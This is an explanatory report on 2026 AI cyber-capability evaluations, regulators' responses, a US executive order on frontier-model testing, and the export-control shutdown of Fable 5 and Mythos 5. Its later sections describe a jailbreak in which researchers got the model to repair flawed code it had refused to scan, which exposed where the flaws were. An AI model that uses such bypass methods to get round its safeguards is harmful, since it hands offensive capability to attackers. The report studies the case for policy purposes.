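Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could not measure their time horizons precisely because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had set the limit partly to compare older and newer models fairly,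 but it makes the newest models look weaker than they are.

The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from data on general software tasks collected by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The research firm Lyptus tested hacking skills with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These results all show that the skills were growing quickly, but not how well the models would cope with a defended network.

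### The meeting at the US Treasury

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury in Washington. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Regulators classify all the banks involved as systemically important, meaning their failure could endanger the wider financial system.

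Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at short notice, although many of the bankers were already in town for another event. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the Trump administration's quarrels with Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute with it over military use of Claude.

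The Fed declined to comment, but Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned talks with the government but no such agreement, and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this kind widely.

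### Central banks and cyber agencies in other countries

The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on Friday, 10 April. Four days later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". He urged central banks and regulators to work out quickly what Anthropic's new model meant for them, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

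On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called Mythos a double-edged sword because it could strengthen banks' defences or help criminals break through them. He wanted all relevant institutions to have it, arguing that the few large American companies with access would otherwise gain an unfair advantage over their competitors (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

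The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and none of them had access to Mythos. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, called the model a "game-changer" in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an interview published on 13 May. He was especially worried that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and that it could study a patch and work out within hours how to attack machines that had not installed it. Banks usually leave minor flaws for later, but Elderson told them to fix these immediately and to search for more with the AI tools they already had. He also suggested that they watch what the banks with access were doing. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Reuters, reported that large American banks were by then rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged.

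Two days after Elderson's interview, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, issued a joint statement to those firms. They said that the best AI models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They also said that firms should be ready to repair many flaws at once, deal with weaknesses in their suppliers' software and recover quickly from an attack. The statement introduced no new requirements. American bank regulators had published nothing comparable by late May, according to American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, so American bankers had mainly the private meeting for guidance.

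The cyber agencies were a little calmer. heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos* reports that Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's NCSC, called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and asked organisations to treat their defences with ten times the urgency. But he told Sky News that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more flaws without inventing new kinds of attack (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*).

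Horne's distinction is only partly reassuring, because criminals and spies already do great damage with familiar kinds of attack, and many more flaws would give them many more openings. But it does mean that familiar defences, such as patching software promptly and controlling passwords tightly, still work. AISI recommended the same defences after its own tests.

Some bankers were also unworried. Christian Sewing, who heads both Deutsche Bank and the German banking association, said that Mythos was no cause for panic, according to Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that eight days after Bailey's warning, an industry group convened by the Bank of England, which Bailey leads, said British finance was "prepared".

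These statements are good evidence of how worried officials were, but they add little to what AISI had measured. Plattner's agency had not been able to test the model and had only spoken with its developers, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Elderson was also describing a tool that his banks could not use.

In July, the ECB went from advising banks to giving them four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks. Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that euro area banks still had no access to the most capable models. The ECB also postponed a yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, according to its *Letter on AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026).

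### The White House objects to wider access

While foreign officials asked for more access, American officials resisted expanding it. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official told Bloomberg the same at the end of April. The Journal's unnamed sources said officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use of the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says security was also a concern.

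Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the Journal's sources were right, part of the objection came from a customer that did not want to share computing capacity. Keeping a dangerous tool away from hackers is a different aim and would call for different rules. The developer could resolve a capacity concern by buying more computers, but the risk of misuse would still depend on who the new users are.

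The Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, but other agencies had begun testing Mythos, and the White House was considering an executive action that might settle the dispute. Axios described officials who saw the company as both a risk and a necessity.

Officials had raised their objection privately. Anthropic did expand the programme on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. The company said it had first worked closely with the US government for several weeks. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day as the expansion.

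### Was the alarm justified?

Sceptics suspected a publicity exercise, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is. *Claude Mythos* (2026), from the German security firm G DATA, warned readers that most of the information came from Anthropic. The suspicion was reasonable in the first days, but it became less convincing after AISI, a government institute with no product to sell, tested the model and saw it complete an attack that no earlier model had finished. AISI did not check Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws, however, and there was more reason to doubt that number.

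Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* summarises the argument of other critics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead of its competitors, but a weaker reason to think the models' hacking skill was harmless, because only a few weeks had passed. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. If two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, others were probably not far behind.

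The sceptics could also argue that cheaper models would have found the same flaws, and Anthropic's own results partly support this. Carlini and colleagues ran three Claude models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash that each model could cause. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest kind and about 100 of the next mildest. Mythos Preview caused 595 of these two kinds together, a little over twice as many as either older model. The difference was much larger for serious attacks, with Mythos Preview taking complete control of ten fully patched programs and the older models taking control of none.

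Older models could already find many flaws, but they rarely turned them into working attacks. A fair comparison also has to give the cheaper model the whole program, because recognising a flaw in a short passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. A model that wrongly flags half the passages it reads would be of little use to a maintainer.

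*Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), by economists at Spain's central bank, argued that even if Mythos turned out to be no better than its rivals, it would still be another step in the steady improvement of tools that both defenders and attackers can use. This is a persuasive reason for banks to prepare. It also counts against relying on restrictions, because the head start that Project Glasswing could give its partners was getting shorter. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open-weight models and the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

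## The US executive order of 2 June 2026

When Mythos Preview appeared, the US government was already testing frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 went further by having the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, decide which models had hacking capabilities that called for special handling. It also offered officials a say in who would get those models first.

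### Testing before the order

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in August 2024. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements.

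On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems.

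The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of the results and did not cover other frontier developers. NIST's announcements did not mention any government role in choosing a developer's early customers.

### The signing that Trump called off

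Some officials wanted a stricter system. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. By 20 May the planned review was voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

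Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office the next day, but he called off the ceremony a few hours before it (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). He said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added (Nextgov/FCW, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

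Some of Nextgov/FCW's sources attributed the delay to several technology executives being unable to attend the signing. But Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, took the industry's objections to him the night before the planned signing. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary system could later become mandatory. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who lobbied against the draft. The industry was divided, as OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, according to The Washington Times (2026). Conservatives were divided too, with Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urging Trump to sign. The scheduling problem may have been real,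 but only the objections explain why the text changed before Trump signed it.

### What changed between the draft and the final order

The signed order differs little from the leaked draft that Gizmodo published. The draft gave the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to "other trusted partners", while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The Washington Times reported that companies feared a long window would delay their products or keep them from sharing models with allied governments that ran their own safety tests.

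The other notable change gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal place in the process. The draft required the officials designing the system to consult the director of NIST, while the final order required them to consult the secretary "through" that director. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the same experts would probably still do the work. Ten days after the order, the department issued the June directive against Anthropic's models.

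Section 3(c), which disclaims any mandatory licence, is identical in both versions, so Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is wrong to describe it as an addition to the final order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for this language. If so, they had secured it before Trump cancelled the ceremony.

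Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. Cooksey is right about the wording, but cutting the window from 90 days to 30 matters more than he allows. Closed models led open ones by only four to seven months, so a 90-day window could have used up between two fifths and three quarters of that lead before any outside defender saw the model, compared with a quarter at most for a 30-day window.

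### Defending government systems and fixing flaws

Executive Order 14409 opens with a statement of purpose, then turns to defence. Section 2 gave the agencies responsible for military and other national security systems until 2 July to prioritise protecting those systems. By the same date, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could support AI flaw detection. The government's personnel office had until 1 August to expand the hiring of security specialists.

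Section 2(d) ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws so that teams did not all scan the same programs and leave others unchecked. It would also confirm the flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

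The clearinghouse was a sensible response to Mythos, but the Treasury was an odd choice to run it. Sara Ann Brackett, a contributor to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), expected confusion. CISA and NIST were already duplicating each other's work on known vulnerabilities, and the government's main vulnerability database had a historically large backlog. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. Companies had reasons to hesitate to take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that a court might later force participants to hand over the vulnerability data they had shared. A central collection of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for hackers.

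### Deciding which models the order covers

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold, the level of skill above which the order treats a model as a "covered frontier model". Officials would measure the dangerous skill directly, which BIS did not do under the Diffusion Rule. Outsiders would not see the tests and might not see the threshold. The government would share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

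The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting other officials. In the order, "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, to decisions about individual models, or to both. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) both interpret it to mean that the director designates individual models.

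Defining the threshold is also technically hard. Vinh Nguyen argues in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model can look unremarkable on its own but become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. Dangerous models will escape review if the threshold is too high, and the few qualified testers will have too much to do if it is too low.

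Section 3(b) ordered the same agencies to design a voluntary framework, also by 1 August. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

Under section 3(c), section 3 may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or other approval for developing or releasing a model. This does not stop officials from using a power they have under another law. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which includes the Commerce Department's authority over exports. The Washington Times therefore overstated the order's effect when it wrote that the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing or approval, as did Lennett in describing it as forbidden.

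Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing fraud and hacking laws against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer expects to finish a model in late August 2026. On 1 August it asks the government whether the model will be covered. Officials have no deadline for answering, and the order leaves open whether the 30 days include the time they spend testing the model to decide. In this example they take three weeks, and the NSA director designates the model on 22 August.

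The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 October, so the government's access can begin on 1 September. During September, officials test the model and perhaps use it to search their own systems for flaws. They and the developer also agree on a list of partners, such as a browser maker, a bank and an electricity company. The partners begin scanning their software on 1 October.

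The developer then releases the model to the public on 1 November, after officials have had it for two months and the partners for one. The order sets no length for the partner stage, and one month may well be too short. Vendors typically take more than three months to fix a flaw, so a patch for one reported on 1 October would probably not arrive until January.

Several accounts of the order got the timing wrong. The Record counted the 30 days back from public release, and the introduction to deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues' collection did the same. Breaking Defense counted them from "publication". Axios had made the same mistake about the draft, and had also reported "up to" 90 days as "at least" 90. In the example, 30 days before public release would be 2 October, a day after the partners got the model, so the government would have no head start over them. Anthropic did not plan to release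 Mythos Preview publicly, so a window tied to public release would never have opened for that model. Under the order's actual wording, officials could have had it from 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic announced its partners.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as one. It is less clear whether a foreign testing body such as AISI also counts. If it does, it might have to wait until the American government has finished. A developer that skips the partner stage or keeps a model for its own staff has no date from which to count back. O'Brien urged the government to cover such internal models explicitly, because companies often use their best models long before releasing them.

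If the September tests alarm officials, they can ask the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The developer can also refuse from the start to take part.

### What observers made of it

The think tank CSIS considered the order timid. Its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the framework is voluntary and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended this practice to more agencies. CSIS is persuasive about testing, but the government's role in choosing partners and the NSA's power to designate models went beyond what CAISI did. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Kit Conklin, writing in the same collection as Brackett, welcomed the light touch as a way to manage the risks without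 losing ground to China. Tess deBlanc-Knowles worried that companies would no longer know which agency to deal with.

Just Security argued that the order is a good foundation for binding rules. It reasoned that hacking skill is easier to test than most other dangers of AI, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, and that a government able to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold could later require a review at that point. Its main criticism was that a reckless developer can ignore the order.

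The argument for testing hacking skill first is convincing, but measuring that skill is less clear-cut than Just Security suggests. GPT-5.5's score in AISI's tests, for instance, depended on the token limit. Officials would have to decide how much computing power, which tools and how many attempts to allow, and those choices could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose views Rosen and O'Brien collected, said that 30 days might be too short for conclusive tests and that the order had no role for independent evaluators. They also wanted the order to cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

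Others thought the framework was voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, based his objection on the order's text: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His point holds for models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The label itself also creates no duty under the order.

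Ropes & Gray described how a voluntary practice could still put pressure on companies. Once most developers take part, a company that stays out looks careless, and others judge it by that practice. Matthew Ferren expected the American developers to join, if only to avoid stricter rules later. A company that joins for this reason is still choosing to do so, but under a threat. The order's text alone is not enough to judge how strong that threat was, and the way officials handled releases over the summer is stronger evidence.

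The order's wording gives more support to the objection about favouritism. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic, for example, was in court with the Pentagon. *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports a similar warning from Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

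Officials could clear one developer's model within days and leave another developer with an equally capable model waiting. The second developer could not show that the NSA had applied a different threshold, because it might never learn what the threshold was. The choice of partners also leaves room for favouritism. A security firm that gets a model early can find flaws and win customers before its rivals have the same tool, yet the order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims of secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

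Some of the secrecy is justified. Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and detailed test results might help attackers. But the government could hide the questions and still publish the threshold, or at least tell each developer its model's score. The order was also arguably an improvement, because officials had already resisted Anthropic's plans for Mythos in private, without a written procedure. The order gave developers a procedure to cite, but section 5 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

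## The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, 12 to 30 June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two models that Anthropic had released that week.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which did not have the cyber safeguards, was available only to partners in Project Glasswing. It replaced Mythos Preview at less than half the price.

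Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. They look for requests about cyber security, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's skills into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had set the classifiers to catch more harmful requests, accepting that they would also flag some harmless ones.

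Outside researchers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another tester tried 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful requests. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that Britain's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

The US government knew the release was coming. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Several unnamed sources said officials had told the company that this would be the first test case for the executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both claims could be true if officials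 approved the model but expected Anthropic to act quickly on any problem.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service. Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with people on several sides to reconstruct what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

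That account, from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, makes the warning look almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes it look more deliberate, reporting that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. A source told Reuters that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). It is also unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks.

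An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday 12 June, trying to persuade it to withdraw the model. The account from a source at Anthropic starts later, with a call at 1pm Eastern time in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The callers cited a "national security threat" but did not describe it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues argued in further calls that the technique was simple and also worked on other models. Nolan, citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that President Trump approved the restrictions. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm, almost three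 hours after the reported deadline. Both models were offline by about 10pm.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later played down Amazon's part. At a House hearing in July, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so officials had little time to evaluate Amazon's finding, although they may have been studying the model before then.

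### What the letter required, and why everyone lost access

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power, and others doubted that it covered a model used over the internet.

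The bureau calls this kind of document an "is-informed" letter. The bureau uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Kessler said such letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That helps explain how the government could act within a day.

Press reports differed on how much Lutnick had explained. Bloomberg, which had seen a copy of the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters, which had also seen a copy, reported that he named the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked "specific details" and that officials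 had described the jailbreak only verbally. These statements are compatible if Lutnick said whom he feared but gave no evidence that those users had obtained the models or were likely to.

Lutnick's order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from access to the two models. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Texas counts as a foreign national. Anthropic decided to switch off both models, which was the only quick way to be sure of obeying the order.

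Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes developers whose automated work stopped mid-task and companies that rushed to find replacements. Some switched to cheaper Chinese models, which was awkward because the directive was meant to keep American technology from China.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration had then acted reluctantly. Most of the other claims about the calls come from unnamed sources.

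| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the government asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Sacks, by name) | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat (unnamed source) |
| How Amodei answered | He said the risk was not serious and refused to fix it (Sacks, by name) | The company never refused to fix anything (unnamed source) |
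| Whether he was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat (unnamed official) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (unnamed source) |
| Why the controls followed | They were a last resort after hours of requests (unnamed officials) | The government had misunderstood the finding (company statement) |

In both accounts, Anthropic told officials that the finding was not serious. Officials had just asked the company to withdraw a model and could easily have taken this as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing the evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing" it as isolated.

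The more important disagreement is about how much warning Anthropic had. If officials had been asking since early morning, the 90 minutes came at the end of a long conversation. If the 1pm call was the first warning, the company had 90 minutes to assess an unspecified threat and withdraw a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Neither version is proven. Anthropic's complaint about the letter is better supported, because it matches Bloomberg's description of the text.

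Sacks also denied that the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts had played any part. Critics doubted this. The events of that Friday are only part of the evidence about motive.

### The report of access by a China-linked group

On 13 June, the news site Semafor published another possible reason for the directive. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026), citing one unnamed person, wrote that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

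The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan wrote that the government suspected the group of using the jailbreak Amazon discovered. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned concern that such a group might use the exploit to get into Mythos. Albergotti's article, as updated that evening, does not connect the suspected access to the jailbreak.

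Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and the company was one of about 50 more that Anthropic later told officials it had added. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Some news reports suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for considering it linked with China.

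According to the same report, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an occasion to do what part of the government already wanted. This would fit Kessler's statement that the decision did not rest on a phone call, and would explain how the department could prepare a new kind of restriction so quickly.

The suspected access remains unconfirmed. In his letter, as Reuters described it, Lutnick wrote about what foreign military intelligence might do with the models but did not accuse anyone of having obtained them. The settlement also looks more like a response to the jailbreak than to the suspected access, because Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5, which would not stop a group that already had Mythos 5.

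### Was the jailbreak narrow?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) summarises her findings in *‘Fix this code’*. Amazon's researchers had given Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to search the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to repair the flaws. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the repairs where the flaws were. Anthropic later said that in one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

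Fox Business relayed a much more alarming claim from the administration's side, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris's account does not support this, because nothing she described involved combining several flaws into a complete attack, the skill that had made Mythos so alarming. She reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, but she described the finding specifically, whereas the officials did not give their evidence.

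Anthropic explained its own view of jailbreaks in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post published on 30 June. The classifiers sort requests by how dangerous they look. Just beyond the clearly safe requests is a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 still refuses. Next come ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities, and then harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. A minor jailbreak gets Fable 5 to answer requests in the safety margin and sometimes ambiguous ones, but only more serious jailbreaks, whether narrow or universal, get it to answer harmful ones.

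Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor and described the work it unlocked as routine defence. That is a little generous because, by the company's own scheme, finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous and a demonstration exploit is closer to attack than a repair is. Still, "narrow" fairly describes what Moussouris saw.

### Did it give attackers anything new?

Even a narrow jailbreak would be dangerous if it gave attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. All eight models Anthropic named could reproduce the one demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and weaker models.

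Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, took a similar view of Amazon's findings. He organised an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could review code similarly. They also argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving. Many signatories do defensive work, so they knew the subject well but also had an interest in keeping the tools.

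The letter's argument goes further than Anthropic's. In the same post in which it defended Fable 5, the company said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Anthropic argued that the underlying model has unusual skills and that Fable 5's safeguards keep users from reaching them. The important question is therefore whether the bypass gave users access to those skills. Showing that weaker models can find the same easy flaws does not answer it, because easy flaws do not distinguish a highly skilled model from a weaker one.

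A better test would use the same bypass on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. If the bypassed Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8 on those flaws, Anthropic would be right that the technique gave attackers nothing new. The company says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The officials' claim has even less support, because they asserted that the bypass was dangerous without showing what it could do on harder targets.

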